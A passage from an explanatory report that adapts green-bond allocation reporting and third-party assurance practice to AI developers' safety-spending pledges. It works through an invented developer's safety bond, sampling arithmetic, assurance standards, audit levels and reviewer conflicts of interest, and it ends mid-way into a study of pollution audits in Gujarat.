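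| Reporting found by Hunt | Bonds | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report | 14 | 9% |
| Categories only, no assurance | 13 | 8% |
| Named projects, no assurance | 25 | 16% |
| Categories only, with assurance | 46 | 30% |
| Named projects, with assurance | 57 | 37% |

The last row makes reporting look better than it was. Accountants usually gave assurance only on a one-page statement by management, and some borrowers named the projects elsewhere in the report. Hunt found that assurance clearly covered the individual projects for only 32 of the 155 bonds, or 21%. For the others, an accountant might have confirmed that the money went to "eligible green projects" without confirming that it went to any particular building or wind farm on the list.

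He then tested whether bonds with an outside review before the sale had better reports afterwards. Among the 141 bonds with a report, those reviewed before the sale tended to have less detailed reports, with a correlation of −0.27 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none). In regressions that controlled for credit rating and several other features, borrowers whose bonds had an earlier review were 21 to 26 percentage points less likely to name their projects. Hunt found no link between an earlier review and later assurance.

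One explanation Hunt offers is that a company that already has a favourable opinion on its plan may feel less need to give a detailed account later. He does not claim that the opinion causes the poorer report. The number of projects could also explain the pattern. A bank that lends to hundreds of small solar installations may routinely commission an opinion and then report by category because the full list is too long. Some of Hunt's regressions included the borrower's industry, but none included a measure of how many projects it financed.

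The Climate Bonds Initiative's findings appear to show the opposite. Among issuers with no outside review, 35% reported how they used the proceeds, compared with 58% of those reviewed only before the sale and 95% of those reviewed both before and after. Part of the last figure is automatic, because the review after the sale requires an allocation report to examine.

The two results are compatible. The Initiative asked whether a report existed, whereas Hunt's negative result concerns how much detail borrowers gave once they reported. When he included the bonds without reports, the relationship between earlier review and detail shrank to −0.11, which could easily be chance. His sample also covered only US corporate issuers, while the Initiative's included governments and development banks across 50 countries. An early review may well suggest that a borrower will publish a report, but investors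 cannot count on that report being detailed.

These findings all concern green bonds. If AI developers behave similarly, a favourable opinion on a safety pledge would be weak evidence that the later reports will be detailed. A developer should therefore commit to the dates and level of detail of its reports when it makes the pledge, since that is when it has the most to gain from making the pledge attractive.

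### Adapting the procedure to an AI developer

The closest equivalent would be a safety bond. The invented developer in the earlier ledger could borrow $1.1 billion and promise to spend it on four of the ledger's categories: alignment research, dangerous-capability tests, monitoring and security. It would leave out post-training because of the arguments over shared costs. A committee that included finance and safety staff would approve each project and give it an accounting code before work began. The finance department would hold the money in a separate account, charge approved costs against it and report every year until the money was spent.

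Under ICMA's rules, a borrower's duty to report ends once it has allocated the money, even if the debt runs for another nine years. This is a bigger drawback for a safety bond than for a wind farm bond, because a wind farm keeps producing electricity after it is built, while safety research and monitoring stop when the funding ends. A developer could spend the full $1.1 billion in a year, publish an excellent report, and halve its safety budget the year after without breaking its promise.

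A labelled share of the budget avoids this because the duty applies every year. No lump sum arrives from investors, so the finance department has to credit the safety account as the company spends. If a developer pledges 11% of R&D and expects to spend $10 billion on R&D, it sets aside $1.1 billion. If R&D turns out to cost $12 billion, the pledge comes to $1.32 billion, and the developer's report should show the missing $220 million as a balance to make up the following year. Without this correction, a fast-growing developer could fall short every year by using an old forecast.

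Compute needs a different rule for unspent balances than money does, because unused chip time can't be saved. If the safety team does not use its chips on Tuesday, another team will, or they will sit idle. The developer therefore has to record the unused chip-hours as a debt and give the safety team the same amount of computation later, on top of its normal share.

Secrecy will be harder to settle than bookkeeping. A developer could argue that a list of its alignment projects would reveal its discoveries to competitors, and ICMA's exception for confidential work would let it report by category. Many green bond borrowers do this even for more ordinary projects. Of the bonds with reports in Hunt's sample, 42% had reports that gave categories instead of a full project list, and more than a third of those reports added some example projects. An AI developer could do the same in public and give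 the complete list to its reviewer in confidence. Readers would then depend heavily on the reviewer, but they would know that somebody outside the company had seen the projects.

### A specimen allocation report

The sample below is the first annual report on the invented developer's $1.1 billion safety bond. The planned amounts come from the ledger, and all amounts are in millions of US dollars.

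| Category | Planned | First recorded | Reclassified | Allocated | Unspent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment research | 200 | 170 | 0 | 170 | 30 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 150 | 130 | +20 | 150 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 400 | 420 | −20 | 400 | 0 |
| Security | 350 | 340 | −60 | 280 | 70 |
| Total | 1,100 | 1,060 | −60 | 1,000 | 100 |

The developer adds these notes:

1. We moved $20 million from monitoring to dangerous-capability tests because one group of computing jobs carried the wrong project code.
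2. We removed $60 million from security. It paid for office networks and staff laptops, which our published list of eligible work excludes.
3. We hold the unspent $100 million in short-term government debt and expect to allocate it within nine months. The $30 million for alignment research is unspent because we hired more slowly than planned.
4. We used none of the bond to refinance work from earlier years.
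5. In the year before the bond, we spent $1,000 million on the same four categories, measured by the same rules.

Moving the computing jobs changes two rows but not the total. Removing the laptops cuts the amount that counts towards the pledge from $1,060 million to $1,000 million and raises the unspent balance from $40 million to $100 million. If the developer published only the final column of allocations, readers would not know that it had first counted office equipment as safety work. They might want to know this when deciding how much to trust next year's figures.

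A corrected report also needs a clear date. If the developer found the laptops after publication, it should issue a new version, keep the old one online and have the reviewer check the change. The EU label already requires an outside review of corrected allocation reports.

The developer goes beyond ICMA's principles in its fifth note. ICMA asks borrowers to report where the bond's proceeds went, but not what they spent on the same kind of work before the bond. For a safety bond, that earlier spending is probably the most useful number on the page.

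### Fungibility and additionality

Suppose the developer spends the whole $1.1 billion on eligible work in the first year, and a reviewer confirms every payment. Suppose also that the developer spent $1.0 billion from its ordinary budget on the same four categories the year before. Its safety spending has then risen by $100 million.

The bond has also freed $1.0 billion of the developer's own money for other uses, such as training a larger model. Investors who bought the bond to support safety have in effect financed $100 million of extra safety work and $1.0 billion of other spending.

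To find the additionality, a reader needs two amounts:

additional spending = eligible spending with the pledge − eligible spending without it

The developer can report what it spent on safety, but nobody can observe what it would have spent without the bond. Last year's spending is a convenient substitute, but it can make the bond's effect look too small or too large. If the developer had been about to cut its safety budget from $1 billion to $700 million, the bond added $400 million rather than $100 million. If instead its R&D budget grew from $8 billion to $10 billion, keeping safety at last year's 12.5% share would have meant spending $1.25 billion. By that comparison, the $1.1 billion it spent on safety was $150 million less than it would have spent without the bond.

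Refinancing can mean that a bond funds no new work. A developer whose terms allowed it to count spending from the previous two years could allocate the entire bond to finished projects the day it received the money. Hunt had the impression that refinancing was fairly common among US green bonds. In its report, one property company, for example, counted money it had spent up to three years before the bond sale.

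Some people in the bond market doubt that green bonds lead to any new projects. Hunt describes a study by the law professors Quinn Curtis, Mark Weidemaier and Mitu Gulati, who interviewed more than 50 market participants. One told them that no issuer was creating new projects to attract this money. Interviewees explained that funds want to hold green bonds but will not accept a noticeably lower return, so borrowers gain little by changing their plans. These are insiders' opinions, not measurements of what borrowers would otherwise have built. Still, a safety bond would have the same problem unless lenders offered the developer a cheaper loan in return for work it had not already planned.

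Defenders of labels can reply that additionality is too high a standard, because labeling existing spending is useful too. Before the bond, outsiders did not know that the developer was spending $1.0 billion on safety. Now they have a breakdown by category and a list of unspent balances. If the developer later cuts alignment research to pay for more security, outsiders will see the change as long as the developer keeps reporting. The label may also help safety staff protect their budget, since a manager who wants the money has to take it from an account that investors are watching.

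The reply is more persuasive about the record of spending than about the duty to spend as promised. Curtis, Weidemaier and Gulati found that 37% of the green bonds they examined contained no contractual commitment to green spending, and that borrowers often qualified or undercut the commitments they did make. ICMA also says that its principles create no rights or liabilities. A borrower that lied about its intentions when it sold the bond could face a claim for fraud, but investors would first have to discover the problem, and would then struggle to distinguish a lie from a change of plan. Hunt points out that bondholders notice at once when a company misses an interest payment but may never learn that it spent the money on something else. To create a real duty, a developer would have to write the spending promise into the contract, with a stated remedy such as a higher interest rate if it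 misses the target.

A label can also do harm if people mistake the headline amount for new money. A government might decide it doesn't need to regulate a company that has just announced a $1.1 billion safety bond, even though the company plans to increase its safety work by less than a tenth of that. The simplest protection is to print last year's spending beside this year's. A developer can go further by promising a minimum for all its eligible spending, whatever the source of the money. If it spent $1 billion last year, it would have to promise $2.1 billion to make the whole bond additional, and few companies would agree to that. But it could promise $1.3 billion and tell investors that $300 million of the bond will pay for an increase.

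### Market proposals that do not earmark money

AI catastrophe bonds, or AI risk bonds, serve a different purpose from safety bonds, though the two could easily be confused because investors would buy both from a company concerned about AI. In an ordinary catastrophe bond, an insurer borrows from investors and keeps the money in safe assets. If a defined disaster happens before the bond matures, the insurer uses the money to pay claims and the investors lose some or all of it. If no disaster happens, they get it back, having earned high interest for taking the risk.

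*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests that large AI incidents may lead to a market in such bonds, which would move part of the risk from insurers to investors. It also warns that the event that triggers payment may not match the actual losses. For example, if an insurer sold a $500 million bond that paid out when an AI system shut down a power grid for two days, an outage of a day and a half would trigger no payment, whatever the damage. Even when the bond did pay out, none of the money would go to research or tests that might have prevented the failure. The bond's price could encourage prevention indirectly if investors charged more to cover careless developers, but each developer would still decide how much to spend on it.

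Moreira Tomei and colleagues also propose that developers publish their compute spending every quarter, divided into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, safety work and inference. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and mid-training adapts it to particular tasks or subjects. The developer would not need to issue a bond or make a promise. Readers could follow safety's share of compute over time and see whether it fell as the company raced to finish a new model, which an annual total might conceal.

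This would help with fungibility because it covers all the developer's compute, including compute that no pledge mentions. If a developer labelled a block of chips for safety and quietly withdrew the same number from other safety work, the total for safety would stay the same. However, a compute figure leaves out salaries and outside contracts, so it would understate a programme that depends mostly on people.

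The proposed categories also overlap. Elsewhere in the paper, Moreira Tomei and colleagues say post-training includes "additional safety work" such as audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers that ran the same tests could therefore report different safety figures unless they agreed which category to count red-teaming in.

According to the paper, larger sums could come from the capital markets. Hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds together manage about $33 trillion, and the paper calculates that 1% of this could mobilise roughly $330 billion for responsible AI. But this money would not necessarily be spent on safety. An investor who moves $1 billion into the shares of a company with good disclosures may buy them from another investor, in which case the company receives nothing. Even if the company sells new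 shares, it can spend the proceeds on more chips for its next model unless it has promised otherwise.

Developers may object that quarterly figures would reveal too much about their plans. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in pre-training, for instance, that a new model is on its way. Moreira Tomei and colleagues respond by pointing to drug companies, which publish their research spending and the progress of clinical trials while protecting their discoveries with patents. This only partly answers the objection, because an AI developer may rely on secrecy where a drug company would have a patent. Publishing the figures one or two quarters late would make them much less useful to competitors, and would matter little to readers tracking whether safety's share was shrinking.

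## What an independent opinion on spending would test

How much readers can rely on an external reviewer depends on what the reviewer examined and when. The green bond market has several kinds of review that sound alike but test different things.

### Four kinds of review

Outside opinions have been part of the green bond market from the start. According to Rose's *Sustainability Verification*, a 2007 climate report alarmed a group of Swedish pension funds, and they looked for environmental projects to finance. Their bank approached the World Bank as a borrower. The funds could not tell whether the World Bank's projects would help the environment, so the parties asked CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, for its view. CICERO provided something similar to what the market now calls a second-party opinion.

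The Climate Bonds Initiative lists the main reviews that borrowers can buy. The table adds what a reader can conclude from a favourable result.

| Review | What the reviewer examines | Usual timing | What a favourable result means | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-party opinion | The borrower's plan | Before the sale | In the reviewer's view, the plan meets a standard | Whether the borrower followed the plan |
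| Assurance | A statement, such as an allocation report | Before or after the sale | The statement is free of material error under stated criteria | Whether the criteria are any good |
| Certification | The plan, then the allocations, against a fixed standard | Before and after the sale | An approved verifier found that the bond meets the standard | Whether the standard is strict enough |
| Rating | The plan's quality, on a scale | Before the sale | The plan scores well on the provider's scale | Whether the borrower's later figures are right |

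The categories overlap. Some second-party opinions include a score, and accounting firms sometimes give assurance, before a bond is sold, that it follows ICMA's principles. The Initiative calls its own certification the market's "gold standard", but it has an interest in promoting a scheme it runs. An AI developer could not get an equivalent certificate for its spending, because there appears to be no accepted standard for what counts as safety work.

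Suppose the invented developer obtains a favorable second-party opinion on its $1.1 billion safety bond in January and spends the money on a larger model in June. The opinion would still be accurate, because it covered only the plan. The lenders might have no remedy, because, as Rose notes, ignoring the published plan does not normally put a borrower in default. Only a review after the spending could establish where the money went, and assurance is the most relevant type of review for that purpose.

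### What the assurance standards require

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes standards for accountants that countries can adopt. Its general standard for assurance outside ordinary financial audits is ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013). Before accepting an assignment, a reviewer must establish that the criteria for judging the report are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that readers will be able to see them. OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge would probably not have met this test, since it gave no unit and no yearly amount. A reviewer following ISAE 3000 would have had to ask for clearer terms or decline to give assurance.

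A reviewer can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer reduces the risk of approving a materially wrong report to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the company prepared its report in line with the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the reviewer accepts a higher risk and states only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes limited assurance as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance, but still meaningful to readers.

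Reasonable assurance also requires more work than limited assurance. Suppose the developer's rules require a committee to approve each safety project before anyone charges costs to it. For limited assurance, the reviewer must consider how the company prepared its report, which might mean reading the rule and asking staff how it works. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer must also establish that the committee exists and does its job. If the reviewer intends to rely on the committee's approvals, ISAE 3000 requires the reviewer to test whether the approval process works, for example by comparing each project's approval date with the date of its first expense. A limited-assurance reviewer who notices something suspicious, such as office laptops in the security budget, must investigate until it is clear whether the report is materially wrong.

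It is unclear which standard would apply to a safety-spending report. ISAE 3000 excludes historical financial information, meaning financial figures about past events that come mainly from a company's accounting system. A report in dollars alone might be excluded on that basis, and the reviewer would then use the standards for financial audits and reviews. ISAE 3000 would better suit a report on chip-hours or headcount. A newer standard, ISSA 5000, takes over assurance of sustainability information from 15 December 2026 and might apply if a developer put safety spending in its sustainability report. According to IAASB, practitioners in the United States use the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for sustainability work, so an American developer's reviewer might follow those instead.

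A developer can also pay for an agreed-upon procedures engagement, which is easily mistaken for assurance. The reviewer carries out checks agreed with the client and reports the factual results. IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) specifies that the reviewer gives no opinion or assurance, and that readers draw their own conclusions. A finding might be that the reviewer compared 59 payroll entries with staff transfer records and that two did not match. The procedures must be clear enough that different people would interpret them the same way. The reviewer could therefore check whether the committee approved each project before its first expense, but not whether each project is really about safety. This kind of engagement could suit a developer in its first year of reporting, provided that the developer doesn't describe the result as an audit.

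### From the criteria to the computing records

The specimen allocation report, in which the invented developer allocated $1,000 million of its bond to safety work, can illustrate what a reviewer would do.

The reviewer first establishes the criteria: the list of eligible work, the rules for shared costs, the period and the unit. The developer could cheat here by writing the definitions after seeing the figures. If spending on alignment research came in below plan, it might widen the category until it met the target. Dated versions of the criteria would reveal the change, as would minutes of the meeting that approved it. The reviewer should obtain the version in force when the year began and compare it with the one in the report.

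The reviewer would next check the spending figures against the audited accounts. The safety rows and everything else should add up to the developer's R&D total of $10 billion. If they come to $10.2 billion, the developer may have counted $200 million twice. A developer could also use the timing of large purchases to count them twice. Chips that cost $500 million and last five years typically appear in the accounts as an expense of $100 million a year. A developer could report the full $500 million as safety spending in the first year, then count $100 million again in each later year. The reviewer would find this in the equipment register, which records the purchase date and yearly charge.

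However, reconciliation with the accounts cannot show how much of the $10 billion went to safety, only confirm the total. Between annual audits, the reviewer may have only unaudited totals to compare.

For compute, the reviewer can compare three sets of records. Logs from a cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, typically record who submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. Cloud companies' invoices show how much capacity the developer paid for. The invented figures below assume the developer rents all its chips at $3 an hour each.

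| Record | Chip-hours (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| Safety compute in the developer's report | 100 |
| Scheduler logs, jobs with safety codes | 88 |
| Scheduler logs, all jobs | 800 |
| Cloud invoices, all chips | 900 |

The developer has reported 12 million more chip-hours of safety work than its logs contain, worth $36 million. The difference may be innocent. The developer paid for 100 million hours that no job used, and it may have divided this idle time among teams in proportion to their use. Safety jobs made up 11% of logged hours (88 million of 800 million), so safety's share would be 11 million hours, which leaves 1 million unexplained. But if the developer charged all the idle time to safety, it could report 188 million hours for the same work. The criteria have to specify how the developer allocates idle time.

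Matching totals would not catch a commercial training run submitted under a safety code. To find one, the reviewer has to look at the job itself, including the software it ran and what the company did with the resulting model. A developer might also edit its logs, so the reviewer should extract them directly from the scheduler and get the invoices from the cloud company. A developer that owns its data centres has no invoices for chip-hours, and its equipment purchases and electricity bills give only a rough check.

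Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, that tracking compute effectively is technically difficult. They expect less intensive audits to take companies' claims about compute largely on trust. They add that a company that can't account for its compute may not know its own activities well, or may be trying to mislead auditors. A spending reviewer who finds a large gap between the logs and the invoices should ask which of these explains it.

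### Sampling payroll and projects

The reviewer tests a sample of salary payments and computing jobs because there are too many to examine individually. Payroll records show that employees exist and were paid, but not what they worked on. Suppose a researcher who costs the developer $600,000 a year moves from alignment to a product team at the end of March, but her pay is still recorded as safety spending through December. The report then overstates safety spending by $450,000. Transfer records, her contributions to the company's code and an interview with her manager would expose the error. For projects, the reviewer can compare the ledger description with the original proposal and the finished work.

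The size of the sample depends on how rare an error the reviewer wants to catch. If 5% of a large number of entries are misclassified, each random draw has a 95% chance of picking a correct one. The chance that a sample of n entries contains no misclassified entry is 0.95ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, the reviewer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

so a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one misclassified entry. Rarer errors require much larger samples.

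| Share of entries misclassified | Entries needed for a 95% chance of including one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The reviewer also has to recognise the error. If the reviewer mistakes a product experiment with a well-written safety description for safety work 40% of the time, a sample of 59 entries has only an 83% chance of finding an error, and the reviewer would need 99 entries to get back to 95%.

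A random sample of entries can also miss the largest errors. In the specimen report, $60 million of the $1,060 million first recorded as safety spending was spent on laptops and office networks. If that were one entry among 2,000, a random sample of 59 entries would have about a 3% chance of including it. The reviewer can instead draw 59 dollars at random and examine the entry each belongs to, which makes larger entries more likely to be chosen. The $60 million entry accounts for 5.7% of the dollars, so this method has about a 97% chance of including it.

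The developer must not choose the sample or know in advance which entries are in it. The reviewer should also draw some entries from outside the safety ledger, because sampling only safety projects would not reveal work that the developer had left out of total R&D.

### When the dispute is about the definition

Sampling works when people agree on what an error is. Suppose the developer's published definition of safety work includes all its post-training, and it reports $2 billion in safety spending, $900 million of it on post-training. A reviewer draws 59 entries and finds that every one meets the definition. A critic who thinks post-training is product development would say that 45% of the money is misclassified. Drawing 5,900 entries would make the reviewer more certain that the developer had followed its own definition, but it would not settle whether post-training belongs in that definition.

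Testing classification therefore involves two questions. The first is whether the developer followed its own definition, which the reviewer can answer using project proposals, experiment records and interviews. If a developer described work on customer complaints as "alignment", for example, the records would show that a product team had requested it. The second is whether the definition is reasonable. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be neutral, so a reviewer can reject a plainly slanted definition. But well-informed people disagree in good faith about how to classify post-training, and a reviewer cannot resolve that disagreement by examining spending records.

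The reviewer can at least check the total with and without post-training. Two specialists could classify the same sample of borderline projects without seeing the developer's labels or each other's answers. If they agreed on 56 of 59 projects, readers could have some confidence that the definition is workable. If they agreed on only 35, the reviewer should tell the developer to rewrite the definition before giving assurance on any total.

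### Issuing the conclusion

Before reaching a conclusion, the reviewer decides how large an error must be to matter to readers. If the limit is 5% of the $1,000 million allocated, or $50 million, the $60 million for laptops would be material and the developer would have to correct it. A percentage limit can be too lenient when a developer has pledged to spend a set amount. A developer that promised to spend $1,100 million and reported $1,102 million would have missed its target if it had overstated its spending by only $5 million.

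If the developer refuses to correct a material error in one category, the reviewer can give a qualified conclusion that accepts the rest of the report. If errors make the whole report misleading, the reviewer should give an adverse conclusion. A reviewer who cannot get enough evidence can withdraw or disclaim, which means giving no conclusion.

The developer can still mislead people about the reviewer's conclusion, even if that conclusion is sound. It might announce that an accounting firm had "audited" its safety budget when the firm had given only limited assurance on a one-page statement of the total. Publishing the reviewer's full report, with the criteria and the level of assurance, would let readers spot the exaggeration.

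### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale for audits of AI developers. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's findings, given the auditor's access and methods. In the table, auditors with "black-box" access can query a model and see its output, and those with "white-box" access can also examine its internal workings. "Grey-box" access falls between the two.

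| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model; some internal documents; staff statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; compute allocation records; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
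| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed compute accounts; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections; site visits at short notice by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with the technology that existed in January 2026. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

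Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with what accountants call reasonable assurance, but the two treat deception differently. Auditors at AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Under ISAE 3000, a misstatement can be intentional, and the reviewer must ask the company about any known or suspected deception and stay alert to signs of it. A spending reviewer giving reasonable assurance therefore could not simply assume that the developer was honest.

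These audits would cover safety and security practices rather than spending. The paper names four kinds of risk for auditors to examine: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. Its long list of information that auditors might need includes compute records, board minutes and organisation charts, but no budgets or payroll. The compute records are mainly for detecting training runs that the company has not disclosed. A developer could therefore pass an AAL-2 audit without anyone calculating how much it spent on safety.

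The proposal could be extended to spending, because it defines auditing partly as the verification of developers' "safety and security claims", and a statement about the safety budget could count as one. The two kinds of review would also share evidence, because a spending reviewer and an auditor looking for secret training runs would both need to check that the compute records are complete. Leaving a large training run out of the records would inflate safety's share. If safety jobs used 88 million of 800 million recorded chip-hours, their share would be 11%, but counting an undisclosed run of 300 million hours would reduce it to 8%.

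### Accountants and AI evaluators

An accounting firm has most of the skills needed for the early steps. Its staff can trace a payment through a ledger, draw a sample and document what they found, and the firm already works under rules on ethics and quality control. The staff are less likely to know whether an experiment on a model's internal activity is alignment research or an attempt to make the product faster. AI evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, could read the code and make that judgement, but many would have little experience of payroll systems or of how companies spread the cost of equipment over several years.

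Under ISAE 3000, the person who signs the conclusion must be trained in assurance and know the subject well enough to take responsibility for that conclusion, but does not have to be an accountant. That person can use outside experts but must evaluate their competence and objectivity, agree on the scope of their work and judge whether it is adequate. IAASB (2026) has amended its requirements on external experts in both ISAE 3000 and the standard for agreed-upon procedures. ISSA 5000 is also open to other professions if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality management, so an AI evaluation organisation could in principle lead a review if it built systems that met those rules.

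For a review of spending, it seems better for an accounting firm to lead and for AI specialists to classify the projects, since most of the evidence is financial. For an audit of safety practices, the AI specialists should probably lead. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar partnerships, in which one lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit and subcontracts the specialist parts. They also note that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing, so a reviewer may have trouble finding a specialist with no stake in the result. (Rules on reviewers' independence are a separate matter.)

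### Limits set by confidentiality

A developer has legitimate reasons to keep some of this evidence from the public. Scheduler logs could reveal the size of its next model, and project proposals could reveal research ideas. Brundage and colleagues describe how other industries protect such material. For example, auditors can work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, and sign agreements that make them liable for leaks. The company can also divide the audit so that each team sees only part of the evidence. This could make a spending review less reliable if nobody can compare the payroll with the compute logs, because the same project may appear in both.

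A developer can keep its project names confidential, but it must disclose how it defines safety work, because ISAE 3000 requires the criteria to be available to readers. If the developer restricts the reviewer so much that the reviewer doesn't expect to be able to reach a conclusion, the reviewer must normally refuse to accept the work as an assurance engagement. Readers can't repeat checks on confidential records, so they need to know at least how many entries the reviewer examined, how many failed and how many the developer withheld.

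Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A spending reviewer could do the same with the sample. Suppose the developer withheld 3 of the 59 entries and the other 56 were correct. The reviewer could report that between 0 and 5% of the sample was misclassified, and count the missing three as errors unless the developer gave a good reason.

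## How payment by the reviewed company affects an opinion

Because the developer chooses and pays the external reviewer, the reviewer can give a more favorable opinion than the evidence supports, even after drawing a good sample and finding misclassified costs such as laptops in the security budget. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in reviews of AI developers' safety spending. Economists have studied the same arrangement in pollution audits and credit ratings, and their results give some idea of how payment by the developer can affect an opinion.

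### Routes of influence

A developer can influence an opinion by choosing the reviewer. Suppose the invented developer wants to count all $900 million of its post-training as safety spending. It asks three firms how they would treat post-training and hires the one that would count the whole amount. That firm may sincerely hold this view, in which case it would have given the same opinion without being paid. The bias comes from the developer's selection, so a rule against false statements would not prevent it.

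A reviewer may hope to be hired again the next year. That hope can lead a partner to drop a finding dishonestly, but it can also sway people who believe they are being fair, especially on borderline questions such as whether an experiment counts as alignment research. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The paper also describes a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. One agency charged the borrowers and the other charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

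The developer may also pay the firm more for other services than for the review. If a firm earns $0.5 million a year from the review and $3 million from tax advice and software for the same client, it could lose $3.5 million a year by giving an unwelcome opinion. If the firm also designed the developer's system for coding safety projects, it would be reviewing its own work, and its staff could miss a flaw because they believe they designed the system well. US law restricts the other services that auditors and rating agencies may sell to the companies they assess.

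A developer can get a misleading result from a scrupulous reviewer by controlling the scope of the work. It could ask for assurance that $1,000 million went to eligible projects but leave total R&D spending out of the assignment, so that nobody checks what share of it went to safety. It could also reserve the right to decide whether to publish, and then withhold a qualified conclusion.

In opinion shopping, the company under review controls both who gives the opinion and what readers see. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, quote Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's, who said that a bank paid only if the agency delivered the rating the bank wanted. If they disagreed, the bank could "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor". Even if every reviewer in such a market were honest and right on average, readers would still see a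 flattering selection of opinions, and how flattering it was would depend on how much the reviewers disagreed.

Payment by the reviewed company can affect the opinion of an honest reviewer, though only a dishonest one would deliberately soften a finding. Hiring people of integrity or punishing those who lie therefore leaves much of the problem in place.

### Whether reputation keeps reviewers honest

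Reviewers can reply that an opinion is worth buying only if readers believe it, so a reviewer that sells favourable opinions ruins its own product. People have long made this argument about rating agencies. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises it as the claim that the rating business depends so much on investors' confidence that no fee could justify risking it. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites a stock analyst according to whom the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) claimed in June 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues". Many top-rated securities collapsed that year and the next.

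A simple model shows when the argument works. Suppose a reviewer finds a material error and must either report it, which loses the client, or overlook it, which keeps the client. Honesty pays if

chance of detection × loss if detected > value of the client

A client that pays a reviewer $0.5 million every year is worth $5 million today at a discount rate of 10% (0.5 / 0.10). If an honest opinion would lose that client, and readers have a 10% chance of discovering a dishonest one, honesty is more profitable only if discovery would cost the reviewer more than $50 million.

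| Chance of detection | Loss needed for honesty to pay (US$ million) |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 5% | 100 |
| 1% | 500 |

In these figures, the whole fee is counted as profit. If the work costs the reviewer 80% of the fee, the client is worth only $1 million, and at a 10% chance of detection the loss needs to exceed only $10 million. The loss has to be larger if the reviewer also sells the client other services. With $3.5 million a year at stake, again counted as pure profit, it would need to exceed $350 million.

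Much of what a reviewer can lose is its other business. Suppose it has N clients of equal value and would lose all of them if somebody exposed a false opinion. The loss is then N times the value of one client, the fee cancels out, and honesty pays if

chance of detection > 1/N

A reviewer with 50 clients has reason to be honest if the chance of detection is above 2%, but with six clients that threshold rises to 16.7%. There are few leading AI developers, so a firm that reviews only them would have few clients to lose. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients, but the partner in charge of the account may worry more about losing her biggest client than about a small risk to the whole firm.

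Delay also weakens the deterrent. At a discount rate of 10%, a loss of $50 million ten years from now equals about $19 million today. To deter the reviewer in the first example, the eventual loss would have to be about $130 million.

The chance of detecting a reviewer's mistake about AI safety spending could be very low. If a developer records $60 million of product work as alignment research and the reviewer accepts it, the mistake might never be discovered. A leak, a lawsuit, or a second reviewer who happened to sample the same entry might reveal it. Outsiders learned of the reported shortfall in OpenAI's compute pledge because people who had worked on it talked to journalists.

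The model leaves out professional pride, as well as fines and the loss of a licence unless one adds them to the reviewer's loss. It also leaves out the fact that a developer commissioning an opinion voluntarily wants to persuade somebody, and so has a reason to pay more for a firm that readers trust. A company that needs a report only to satisfy a rule doesn't have that reason.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

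Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat were in that position. Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor for false reports.

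Plants that reported what they paid for an audit had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Through random assignment, they put 233 plants under a reformed system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the usual one. The reform had several parts:

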